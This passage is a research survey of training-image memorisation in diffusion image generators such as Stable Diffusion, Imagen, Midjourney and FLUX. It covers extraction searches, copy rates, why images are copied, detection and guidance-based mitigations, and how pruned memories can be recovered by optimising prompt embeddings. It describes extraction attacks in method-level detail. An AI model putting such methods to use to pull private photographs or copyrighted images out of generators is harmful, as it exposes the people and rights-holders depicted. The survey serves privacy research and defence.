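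SolidMark, a method by Kriplani and colleagues, tests whether a model has memorised an individual image without waiting for the model to generate a copy. Before training, they add a border to each image in a random shade of grey. After training, they give the model the image and its caption, ask it to fill in the border, and compare the average shade with the original. Nothing in the picture predicts the shade, so a model that repeatedly gets it right must have stored it together with the image.

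Some predicted border shades will be right by luck. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 images and counted 1,085 predicted borders within 0.1 of the correct shade and 68 within 0.005. If they queried all 5,000 images and the shades ranged evenly from 0 to 1, random guessing would give counts of about 1,000 and 50. When they rotated the queried images by two degrees, the stricter count fell to 45. This fits their view that the method detects memory of exact pixels, but few images are above chance. The method also works only for images that had the border during training, and it may underestimate memorisation of duplicates because each copy gets a different shade.

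### Likeness and style

Stable Diffusion can generate a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that is not close to any single training photograph. In the example Carlini and colleagues examined, the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. The portrait is not memorised by their definition, or by any other that requires a match with a particular image. The model has learned what Obama looks like, presumably from many photographs. Carlini and colleagues note that this can still harm a person's privacy, so a model that rarely copies training images may still reveal information about people.

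A likeness can also be a partial copy. Yarkoni and colleagues found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made Stable Diffusion generate a real person's face. They trace such faces to product photographs in which the same person models many designs. Unlike the Obama portrait, this result can be compared with a source image, and FB-Mem could in principle detect it.

Imitating an artist's style is even further from copying an image. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of paintings and artists. Some results reproduced details of well-known paintings, while others had the artist's style but different content. Pixel distance and SSCD are designed to match particular images, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that a style wasn't imitated. Somepalli and colleagues consider the similarity needed for "replication" subjective, and note that it may depend on the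 observer and on how varied that kind of image is.

### An image that appears a thousand times

Suppose a training set of a million images contains one photograph a thousand times, and the trained model produces this photograph in one of every thousand samples. Those samples are copies, but the model produces the photograph at the same rate as it appears in the training set.

Whether the model has memorised the photograph or learned the distribution depends on which distribution is meant. The empirical distribution gives each of the million entries in the training set the same probability. The photograph fills a thousand of those entries, so its probability is 0.001 and the model is correct by this standard. Repeating every image a thousand times would not change this distribution, because only relative frequency matters.

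Whether the repeats belong in the data distribution depends on why the photograph was repeated and what the distribution is meant to describe. If it describes images as they occur on the web, a famous painting or a product photograph does appear on many pages. A new collection of a million web images would again contain it about a thousand times, and a model that never produced it would be wrong. But if a faulty program downloaded one page a thousand times, a new collection would contain the photograph once or not at all, so the model has learned an error in the data collection. The repeats should also not count if the distribution is meant to describe distinct photographs.

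Majhi and Bagchi's comparison can separate these cases only if the held-out images come from a newly gathered collection. In a random split of the original collection, copies of the photograph fall on both sides, so the model shows no preference for the training half and the comparison misses the faulty program. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, treating a passage as memorised only if it is more probable than comparable text the model never saw.

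A model that takes prompts also learns a distribution of images for each prompt. If no other training image has the photograph's caption, always returning the photograph for that caption is the perfect fit described in the previous section. But a user who types the caption may expect many different pictures that match it.

Carlini and colleagues' definition of extraction does not depend on any of these distributions. The photograph is extractable, since anyone could probably obtain it by generating a few thousand images. It is also eidetically memorised if the limit k is 1,000, but not if k is 100.

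## How often image generators reproduce training images

Researchers have measured copying in two ways. Some search a model for as many copied training images as they can find, using the prompts most likely to produce them, which shows what the model can reproduce. Others generate images from a sample of prompts and count how many closely match a training image, which estimates how often copies appear for that kind of prompt. The published figures range from less than one in a million to about 40%, mostly because they have different denominators.

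### Extraction from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In the best-known search, from 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. They expected the model to copy duplicated images most readily, so they looked for near-duplicates using CLIP, a network that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 images for each from different random starts, or 175 million in all. They used fewer and larger denoising steps than usual, which lowered image quality but made generation about ten times faster.

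Carlini and colleagues' method finds candidate memorised images without using the training images. Two random starts normally give different pictures for the same prompt, so a picture that recurs is probably memorised. The program generated 500 images per prompt and flagged the prompt if at least 10 were nearly identical to one another. Ordinary pixel distance would have flagged many unrelated pictures with the same grey background, so the program cut each image into 16 tiles, compared the matching tiles of two images, and used the largest distance. The researchers looked at the originals only to check the results.

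Carlini and colleagues found 94 images within their distance threshold of 0.15 and recognised 13 more near-copies by eye among the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates, for a total of 107. Their preprint gives 109, which later papers often repeat, but the published conference version corrects the total. The 50 highest-ranked images were all genuine copies, and more than half of the candidates were genuine even when the list was long enough to include all 107.

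Of the copied images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training set, though 100 copies make up less than one in a million of its images.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the search on Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter Google model that was not open to the public. They used only the 1,000 most duplicated images, again with 500 attempts each, and the model reproduced 23 of them. This rate of 2.3% is about 75 times the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list of duplicated images, where copying is probably rarer.

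Testing unusual images gives a fairer comparison of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Carlini and colleagues ranked training images by average distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation and tested the most isolated. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images, and none of the 3 had a duplicate in the training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000, whereas it would have reproduced about 60 at Imagen's rate. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

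They also trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 tiny photographs, and generated about 65,000 images from each. This time they compared the output directly with the training set, which an outsider usually could not do. Across all 16 models, they found copies of 1,280 different photographs, about 2.5% of the dataset. Each model copied at least 80 photographs on average, or about 0.3% of its 25,000 training images. The average may be higher because several models could have copied the same photograph.

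At least 12 of every 10,000 generated images in this experiment were therefore copies, whereas Gu and colleagues found none among 10,000 images from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Their larger training set may explain the difference, and so may their similarity test, which misses copies of duplicated photographs.

### A faster search, and copies from Midjourney

Generating 175 million images takes a lot of computation. Webster, also in 2023, noticed that memorised images can appear after a single denoising step, when other prompts still give only a blur. He took the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images and measured how much the denoiser changed pure noise in one step. He kept the 30,000 captions that produced the largest changes, generated four one-step images for each, and looked for edges that recurred in the same places across the four. He estimated that this check takes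 about 2,000 times less computation than generating 500 finished images per caption.

In one study, Stable Diffusion 1 produced 71 exact copies of training images, 45 template copies, which match a training image except in one region, and 37 copies of training images that were not paired with the prompt. Two popular models that other developers adapted from Stable Diffusion 1 also copied training images, and one of them, Realistic Vision, produced 90 exact copies.

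Newer models produced fewer copies. Webster's table lists 21 template copies and four exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, although he reports no exact ones in the text. DeepFloyd IF, from the same period, produced 15 template copies and two exact ones. But Webster tested DeepFloyd with only the 500 most promising prompts from his search of Stable Diffusion 1, so he couldn't find images that only DeepFloyd had memorised. Yarkoni and colleagues later found templates in DeepFloyd that were absent from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

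Midjourney is a commercial service that does not disclose its model or its training data. Webster typed about 100 of his prompts into version 4 by hand, varying the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared. He obtained two exact copies, eight template copies and five copies of other training images.

In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) started with ten well-known pictures, many of celebrities, of which earlier investigators had obtained near-copies from Midjourney version 6. They gave Midjourney each picture as a starting image and asked for variations, then did the same with control pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 had made from the same captions. Variations of the ten pictures stayed closer to their starting images than variations of the controls did, which fits the view that Midjourney had trained on the originals. The ten pictures show that version 6 could produce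 near-copies, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did, because investigators had chosen them for having been copied.

### How often a sample of prompts gives a copy

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images from 9,000 captions, sampled from a subset of 12 million images on which the model had received extra training. Yarkoni and colleagues counted 170 generated images (1.9%) that contained copied material. The similarity threshold was loose enough to include images that shared only an object or a background with a training image. The choice of captions also made copying more likely, because an image picked at random from this subset had roughly 11 duplicates.

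Few users type training captions, so the same group next tested prompts that people had entered into Stable Diffusion. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) drew 100,000 of these prompts from the DiffusionDB collection, generated images with version 2.1 and compared them with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the set. About 1,200 generated images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5 on SSCD, the copy-detection score described earlier.

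This figure could be too low or too high. Somepalli and colleagues think it is too low, because their search probably missed some matches. They also found that some high scores came from images with simple textures, which resemble many pictures without copying any of them. Other matches were harder to dismiss, such as one between an image generated from the prompt "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm" and a picture of orchids. The picture's caption has nothing in common with the prompt, so neither the user nor a filter that reads prompts could have predicted the match.

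In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) generated one image for each of 5,000 captions picked at random from a 12-million-image subset of Stable Diffusion 2's training data. In 67 cases (1.3%), the result had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to some image in that subset. CLIP is more sensitive to what a picture shows than to its exact appearance, so a new picture of the same subject can also pass this test. One of the captions was "Vincent Van Gogh Cafe Terrace At Night", for which almost any faithful image would resemble the original painting.

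Reißinger and colleagues then generated 75 more images for each of the 67 captions, with a short instruction in front, and 2,082 of these 5,025 images passed the same threshold. (They describe this 41% as a share of 20,100 images, but that total includes three other ways of wording the prompts.) So even a caption that has produced a close match usually doesn't produce another on the next attempt. Some of the 4,933 captions that they set aside after one image would probably have given a match on a later attempt, so the share of captions that can produce one is likely to be higher than 1.3%.

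These samples gave copying rates of 1.9%, 1.2% and 1.3%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies used different prompts and tests. A test that wrongly flagged one image in a hundred would give a rate of about 1% even for a model that copied nothing. Comparing these rates with the rates for images outside the training set, as Majhi and Bagchi do, would show how much of each is real copying.

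### Copying without training captions

Most of these results depend on information that ordinary users lack. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (June 2026) lists what earlier extraction methods relied on, including known captions, a searchable training set and several models trained on different data.

Yarkoni and colleagues found copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 108 short product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts", from the category lists of online shops, added a decoration such as "Floral", "Galaxy" or "blue" to each, and generated 11,400 images in total. A segmentation program masked the printed design in each image, and a second program searched for images that were nearly identical outside the masked area. The researchers also inspected the images by eye and traced many of them to product photographs with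 Google's image search.

Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one copied template, and together they produced 67. The number of templates rose steadily as the researchers added phrases, so a longer list would probably have produced more. The researchers tried each phrase about 100 times, in a product category where shops reuse the same photographs, so the 40% success rate is a poor guide to how often prompts for landscapes or portraits would produce copies.

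This kind of copying can happen when users aren't looking for it. Yarkoni and colleagues found a real user's prompt, "Walter White wall mural", in DiffusionDB. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an image from it that contained elements of an existing product picture. Some copied elements appeared in fewer than ten of the images for a prompt, and occasionally in only one, so Carlini and colleagues' clique method would have missed them.

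Models that take no prompt can also reproduce training images. Researchers had often regarded these unconditional models as fairly safe, because an attacker has no caption to steer them with. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a substitute for the caption. They generated many images with the model, grouped similar ones into clusters, and discarded the loosest clusters, because memorised images are most likely to lie in the dense ones. They then trained a classifier to predict an image's cluster while the image is still noisy, and used it to steer new samples towards a randomly chosen cluster. For Stable Diffusion, where such a classifier would take a lot of computation to train, they fine-tuned a small add-on to the network instead.

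A model trained on 25,000 celebrity photographs produced no images with an SSCD score above 0.6 in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, and about 15 with steering. Steering increased weaker matches much more, raising the share of images scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 from 5% to 21%, but most studies would not count these as copies. On ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, steering produced one image above 0.6 in 2,560 attempts.

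Chen and colleagues also generated 512,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. About 0.13% scored above 0.6, but these matched only around 30 different training images. The test could not reveal new memorised images because it compared the output only with images already known to be memorised. The main version of the method also requires access to the model's weights, which limits it to downloadable models. Their results do show that removing the prompt is not enough to prevent copying.

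### Newer models

No extraction rate appears to have been published for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, or for the current image generators of OpenAI and Google. The evidence on recent models consists of examples. Yarkoni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 with the phrases that had triggered copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found some template copying in each, but less than in the older models.

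Stable Diffusion 1.4 had reproduced a beach towel photograph. Version 3.5 no longer did so in response to the short phrase, but it still returned distorted versions when researchers entered the shop's full product description. For the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", Midjourney 4 had produced a nearly exact copy of the source image, while version 6.1 produced an image that closely resembled it. Because the researchers reused old phrases, they could have missed templates that only the newer models had learned.

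Reproduced images are difficult to count accurately when a model's training data is closed. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, so researchers could compare every suspected copy with the originals. Midjourney's training data is closed, so they have to search the web for the source of each suspected copy. They would miss a copy if the original was no longer online or the search engine did not recognise it.

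### What each figure is a share of

| Study | Result | Share of | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 107 of 160 million (0.00007%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images | Near-copy of the whole image |
| Carlini and colleagues | 107 of 350,000 (0.03%) | Captions of its most duplicated images, 500 attempts each | Near-copy of the whole image |
| Carlini and colleagues | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | Imagen's most duplicated images, 500 attempts each | Near-copy of the whole image |
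| Carlini and colleagues | 1,280 of 50,000 (2.5%) | CIFAR-10, across 16 models and a million attempts | Unusually close to one training image |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 1,200 of 100,000 (1.2%) | Images from real users' prompts | SSCD above 0.5 |
| Reißinger and colleagues | 67 of 5,000 (1.3%) | Random training captions, one attempt each | CLIP similarity above 0.85 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 43 of 108 (40%) | Product phrases, about 100 attempts each | Copied template |

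In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) writes that lawyers on opposite sides of the copyright dispute over image generators cite his papers, some as evidence that models violate copyright and others as evidence that they don't. This worries him because he wrote the papers about privacy and security.

The 107 copies that Carlini and colleagues found are a lower bound. They used captions from only about 0.2% of the 160 million training images, plus the 10,000 outliers, and counted a copy only if it was nearly exact and came back at least ten times. Dividing 107 by 160 million would treat the whole training set as if they had tested it. Nobody can reliably scale the figure up, either. Applying the rate for duplicated captions to the full training set would give about 49,000 copied images, which is probably far too many, because they chose the captions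 most likely to produce copies.

Even a very low rate of copying can produce many copies when a service is popular. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so one copy per million images would mean 4,000 copies a week. It is unknown whether the real rate is higher or lower.

In Carlini and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion, the copies they counted made up at most 0.03% of the 175 million generated images, even though they had picked prompts that favour copying. Each of the 107 copied training images appeared between 10 and 500 times. Chen and colleagues nevertheless give a range of 0.5% to 2% and write that Carlini and colleagues confirmed it, and Reißinger and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues for a similar figure. The figure of about 2% comes from Somepalli and colleagues' looser test, which also counts partial copies. Some of those are real copies of a product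 photograph or a background, which Carlini and colleagues' test would miss, and others only look similar.

Copying is also spread unevenly across captions, which the averages don't show. At least 2% of the images generated from each of the 107 captions were near-copies, while most of the other captions produced none that the search could detect. A user who types an unusual prompt is therefore unlikely to receive a near-exact copy, but the chance that a model can reproduce a photograph found on hundreds of web pages is much higher than the averages suggest.

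## Why some images are copied, and whether it can be prevented or undone

A model that reached the minimum of its training loss would copy every training image, but real models copy only a few. The chance that a model copies a particular image depends on how often the image is repeated in the training set, how specific its caption is, how unusual the image is, and how large the model is relative to the training set. Guidance, which pushes samples towards the prompt, makes copying more likely.

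### Repeated images

The training program picks images at random, so an image stored 1,000 times counts 1,000 times as much in the average loss as an image stored once. If a network can't fit every image, fitting the duplicated image closely therefore reduces the average loss more than fitting a unique one. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared at least 100 times in its training set, but their search was biased towards this result because they used the captions of duplicated images.

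Deleting only exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates in the training data, because websites resize, crop and compress the same picture differently. Comparing every pair among 160 million images would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons of 786,432 pixel values each. To choose their prompts, Carlini and colleagues instead compared the 512 numbers that CLIP produces for each image, which takes over 1,500 times less computation. A developer can use the same method to delete near-duplicates before training.

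Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on a deduplicated subset of the LAION web collection, and it copies whole images much less often than version 1.4. Webster's search found 71 exact copies from version 1 and at most four from version 2. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) tested version 2.0 only on template copies because they considered exact copies too rare. Deduplication probably explains much of the drop, but the two versions also differ in their text encoders and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

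Deduplication worked less well for templates, which fell only from 45 to 21 in Webster's search. A deduplication program that compares whole images may keep shop photographs that show the same sofa with different wall art, and the sofa then stays in the training set hundreds of times. Removing such repeats would require comparing parts of images, which takes far more computation.

### Specific captions

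Gu and colleagues found that labels can cause copying even when they contain no information about the images. Their model trained on all of CIFAR-10 produced no copies. When they gave the photographs random labels and trained the model to use them, more than 65% of the images it generated were copies.

A random label narrows the set of images that the best denoiser averages over, even though it is unrelated to what the picture shows. If 50,000 images share 10,000 labels, each label has five images on average. Picking one of those five from the label and the noisy pixels is much easier for the network than picking one of 50,000 from the noisy pixels alone. A long web caption with a person's name or a product number has the same effect, because few other images share it.

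If a photograph appears 1,000 times with the same caption, training strengthens the link between that caption and that photograph 1,000 times. Somepalli and colleagues therefore proposed giving training images more varied captions. This should weaken the link between one particular wording and one image, although the image still appears in training just as often.

Rewording a prompt after training does not reliably prevent copying. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to paraphrase the captions of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised. For seven of the images, they found no valid paraphrase that stopped the model from copying the image.

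### Model size

To compare models, Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set at which at least 90% of the images a model generates are copies. They trained every model for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, because copying increases with training and stopping early would have hidden it.

Widening the network from 128 to 320 channels raised this limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Deepening it had a weaker effect. The limit rose as depth increased from two to six blocks per resolution, then fell, and a 12-block network with 138 million parameters had a limit of only 1,000 to 2,000 images. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor predictor of copying.

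The widest network had 219 million parameters, or about 44,000 for each of the 5,000 images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had fewer than six parameters per training image. The models and images differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that Stable Diffusion could copy only a small fraction of its training set. This fits the finding that it mainly copied images repeated many times.

Larger images also lower the limit, which was about 8,000 images at 8 by 8 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 1,000 at 32 by 32. For the exact optimum, extra pixels make it easier to tell which training image produced a noisy input, but a real network has to learn all those pixels, so larger images are harder for it to copy. The variety of the images made little difference. The limit fell only slightly when Gu and colleagues replaced some of CIFAR-10's dogs with pictures from the 123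 dog categories of the larger ImageNet collection.

Developers can reduce copying by training on more images or using a smaller network. But smaller networks usually produce worse images, and developers have been moving towards larger ones.

### Unusual images

An image with no close neighbours in the training set is easier to single out. For the best denoiser, the odds that a noisy input came from one training image rather than another depend on the distance between the two images divided by the noise level. If an image's nearest neighbour is twice as far away, the denoiser can identify the image with the same confidence at twice the noise. The sampler then settles on it earlier, and fewer similar images shift the denoiser's average away from it.

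The evidence from large models consists mainly of three images that Imagen reproduced, which are too few to give a reliable rate. But none of the three had a duplicate in the training data, so they show that deduplication can't prevent all copying.

Deleting unusual images would also limit what a model can learn. Carlini and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's theory that classifiers have to memorise to generalise well, and suggest that it may extend to generative models. If only one training photograph shows a rare bird, a model that ignores it can't learn what the bird looks like. Some training methods detect signs of memorisation and skip the images that show them. Zhao and colleagues warn that such methods rely on guesses about which images the model will memorise and may suppress harmless but rare subjects. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image, also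 reduces image quality.

Adding similar images to the training set is less drastic than deleting the unusual one. If the set contains 20 different photographs of the bird, the best denoiser averages over all of them until late in sampling. Developers can rarely collect similar photographs for millions of unusual images, but they could for a few they know are at risk of being copied.

### How guidance strengthens a copy

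*How Diffusion Models Memorize* explains mathematically how a memorised image and its caption lead to a copy. It analyses two estimates of the finished latent at each sampling step, one made with the prompt and one without. Guidance adds g times their difference to the estimate made without the prompt, just as it does with noise predictions.

At the first step, the input is almost pure noise. Without a prompt, the best estimate is close to the average of all training latents. For a memorised pair, the caption is enough to identify the image, so the estimate with the prompt is already close to the copy. The guided estimate is therefore approximately

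average + g · (copy − average)

Suppose one latent value is 0.4 on average and 0.7 in the copy. With a guidance scale of g = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.65, far past the copy's value.

The sampler mixes only a little of this estimate into the next noisy latent. If the first step raises the signal share from 0.005 to 0.01, the guided estimate gets a weight of about 0.03 and contributes about 0.08 to the new value, compared with 0.01 for a step without the prompt. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the change is too small to notice in a single value. But a Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 values. If all of them differ from the average by 0.3, the combined shift towards the copy is about 8.5 times as large as the random variation in that direction. Without amplification (g = 1), it would be only 1.1 times as large.

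Both estimates at the next step start from this shifted latent. The estimate without the prompt therefore also moves towards the copy, even though the network doesn't receive the caption when making it. As it approaches 0.7, the overshoot shrinks:

| Estimate without prompt | Estimate with prompt | Guided estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
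| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last step outputs the guided estimate and keeps nothing of the noisy latent, so the earlier overshoot disappears. If the estimates with and without the prompt are both 0.7, the output is 0.7 for any value of g. If the estimate without the prompt were 0.69, the output would be 0.765, so a small disagreement still matters.

The derivation assumes that both estimates are the best possible averages, which real networks only approximate. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 captions, at g = 7.5 and 50 steps, and counted 135 captions as memorised. The first estimate with the prompt was closer to the training image for these captions than for the other 311. The distance then fell sharply during the first few steps for the memorised captions, but grew for the others. The final images most similar to their originals also tended to be those for which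 the prompt had most strongly changed the next estimate without the prompt.

Lowering g only partly prevents copying. At g = 1, the guided estimate in the example is 0.7 at every step, so the sampler still produces the copy. Guidance makes copying more reliable when the estimate with the prompt is only partly right, but it does not create the link between caption and image.

### Detecting a copy while the model generates it

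This account explains a widely used test by Wen and colleagues, which needs no access to the training images. The test measures how much the prompt changes the model's noise prediction. In the example, a memorised caption moves the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. An ordinary prompt might move it only to 0.45, because the estimate is then an average of the many images that fit the prompt. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* shows that, at any given step, ranking prompts by the difference in predicted noise gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in estimated latents. A service could run the test on the first step and stop before producing an image.

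A small difference between the two estimates does not always mean that the prompt is safe, because they also agree once both have reached the copy. Suppose the model gives the copy a probability of 90% with the caption and 0.1% without it. The table shows what happens as the noisy latent comes to favour the copy over other images.

| Evidence in the latent for the copy | Probability with prompt | Probability without prompt | Gap |
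|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 points |
| 10 to 1 | 98.9% | 1% | 98 points |
| 10,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 91% | 9 points |

The gap widens and then closes, and the difference in the experiments also peaked early and then declined. A detector that used only the last steps might therefore miss a copy that was easy to detect earlier.

Other tests use the cross-attention between the prompt and the image. Stable Diffusion's text encoder always produces 77 vectors, which represent a start marker, the prompt's words or word fragments, an end marker and padding. Ren and colleagues found that, for memorised prompts, attention concentrates on a few of these vectors, especially those for the end marker and the padding, which summarise the whole prompt.

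Zhao and colleagues found that the end marker received unusually high attention in exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but several other positions often had even larger peaks. In template copies from version 2.0, the end marker received less attention than normal during the early steps, so a rule based only on the end marker would miss many of these copies.

Their own detector finds the peaks separately for each prompt. It takes the highest attention each position receives anywhere in the image, calculates the mean and standard deviation of these values, and flags positions whose value is more than about three standard deviations above the mean. It repeats this at every sampling step because new peaks can appear later.

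Tests of this kind depend on a threshold, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unconsciously Forget* that choosing it manually makes such methods inconsistent. If the threshold is too low, the method changes harmless images, and if it is too high, copies get through.

### Reducing copying without retraining

A service that detects a likely copy can, for example, leave guidance off at first and switch it on later, as Jain and colleagues proposed. The early steps then move towards some other image. Suppose the noisy latent favours other images over the copy by 1,000 to 1 when guidance starts. A caption that would have given the copy a probability of 90% now gives it only 0.9%. But if the network had linked the caption to one image with complete certainty, even late guidance would produce the copy.

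Another option is to alter the prompt, most simply by adding random words. Wen and colleagues use gradient descent to change the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that the network receives, until the prompt has less influence on the noise prediction. Ren and colleagues block attention to the prompt's end marker and padding. Han and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and search for starting noise with which it has less influence.

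Zhao and colleagues' method, GUARD, predicts the noise three times at each step, once without the prompt, once with the prompt as usual, and once with reduced attention to the positions that their detector flagged. The sampler moves towards the prediction with reduced attention and away from the usual one. Steering away from the copy without something to move towards can produce an incoherent image.

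They compared the methods on prompts whose ordinary output scored above 0.7 on SSCD, the copy-detection score. The table gives the average SSCD similarity between the generated images and the originals, where lower is better.

| Method | Exact copies, version 1.4 | Templates, version 1.4 | Templates, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random words added | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
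| Adjusted prompt embedding | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Attention to end marker and padding blocked | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Exact copies are much easier to prevent than templates. On version 1.4, the best result for templates was 0.479, which is below the usual threshold for a copy but well above the scores for unrelated images. Since that figure is an average, some individual images could still score above 0.7. The ranking of methods changes from column to column, so the best method for one model or kind of copy may not be the best for another.

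The comparison shows each method at the setting that reduced copying most while still keeping images reasonably well matched to their prompts. For exact copies, the CLIP score for this match fell from 0.346 to between 0.256 and 0.267 with the methods in the table. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the prompt was the copied image's own caption and few new images would fit it as well.

Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, try to preserve more of the prompt's content. During the first few sampling steps, their method spreads the attention on each position over its neighbours, then doubles the weight on the words and cuts the weight on the padding to a tenth. With their narrowest spreading, a word keeps about 40% of its original attention, and doubling raises that to about 80%. The position that triggered the copy has less influence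 than before, but the total weight on the prompt's words is higher.

On 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, one setting of Joo and colleagues' method and one setting of the starting-noise method produced images with the same average similarity to the originals, 0.2265. Joo and colleagues' images matched the prompts slightly better, with a CLIP score of 0.273 against 0.265. Their method needs no extra runs of the denoiser. In one example, the training photograph showed a performer playing a guitar, and their method produced a picture of the same person singing into a handheld microphone.

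*Broken Memories* (2026) combines detection and correction at every step, because images from memorised prompts move towards the copied training image very early. It reports that most earlier methods either left copies in place or damaged the image. All these methods leave the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can switch them off, though this matters less for a service that runs the model on its own computers.

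### Whether a model can forget an image

For downloadable models, developers would have to remove the image from the weights. Two methods do this by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). NeMo switches off neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying it by the typical size of the signal it receives, compares that score with the one for an empty prompt, and removes the highest-scoring 1% of weights in another type of layer.

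Both appear to work when tested with the original captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues then used a method they call DoRI to search for other inputs that could reproduce the images. DoRI starts with the caption's embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the pruned network denoises the memorised image better. After 50 adjustments, the resulting embedding is used to generate ten new images from random noise. The memorisation rate is the share of memorised images for which at least one of the ten scores above 0.7 on SSCD.

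| Model and treatment | Rate with original captions | Rate with optimised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Version 1.4, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Version 2.0, NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Version 2.0, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Both versions show the same pattern, but the figures for version 2.0 come from only 32 images, so one image changes the rate by 0.03. Version 1.4 has a larger set of known copies, and the table's figures for it refer to exact copies.

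A serious objection to this test is that, with enough adjustments, DoRI's search could force almost any picture out of the model, whether or not the model had memorised it. The search uses the memorised image, which Carlini and colleagues' definition of extraction forbids. The embedding also contains 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent it has to produce.

Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed that the search can reproduce images the model had not memorised, but only after about 500 adjustments. With 50, it reproduced at most 2% of them. By contrast, after pruning with NeMo, a single adjustment restored 73% of memorised images. Even pictures the model had generated itself, and could therefore certainly produce, took up to 200 adjustments. This difference is good evidence that the pruned networks still contained information about the memorised images.

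### Where the memory sits

Pruning assumes that a small set of weights is responsible for each copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by searching for one memorised image from 100 random starting embeddings. All 100 searches recovered the image, and the successful embeddings were widely scattered, with no cluster around the original caption or any other point.

They also found that different embeddings that produced the same image caused activations inside the network about as different from one another as those from captions of different memorised images. As a result, the pruning methods chose different weights depending on which embedding they used. Wanda's choices for two embeddings overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo seemed more consistent, but partly because the researchers counted a layer in which it chose no neurons as perfect agreement.

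These results suggest that pruning blocks one route from a caption to the image but leaves others open. Even after five rounds of searching for new inputs and pruning the neurons they activated, NeMo left 99% of the images recoverable. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda reduced that share to 1%, but the FID rose from 14.4 to 37.3, a large loss of quality. Quality also fell for ordinary prompts on the same subjects as the memorised images.

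Kowalczuk and colleagues examined only the layers that the pruning methods use, so they cannot rule out that some other part of the network stores an image locally. An image could also depend on many weights without being spread evenly over all of them. But a model can clearly stop responding to a caption and still be able to reproduce the image.

Jin and colleagues prune FLUX, a newer model, to try to suppress copyrighted characters and celebrities in general rather than individual training images. They keep the parts of the network needed for neutral prompts and remove others. With their medium setting, the share of celebrity prompts for which GPT-4o detected the protected content fell from 51% to 17%, with little change in FID. Pruning may have removed the content or only blocked the usual prompts for it.

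### A more robust way to remove an image

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose a remedy that changes all the weights of the denoiser. They generate several substitute images for each memorised one, using a pruned model so that the substitutes fit the caption without copying the original. Then they search for embeddings that still trigger the original and train the network to produce the substitutes in response. They repeat the search as the network changes, and mix in ordinary training images to preserve the model's general ability.

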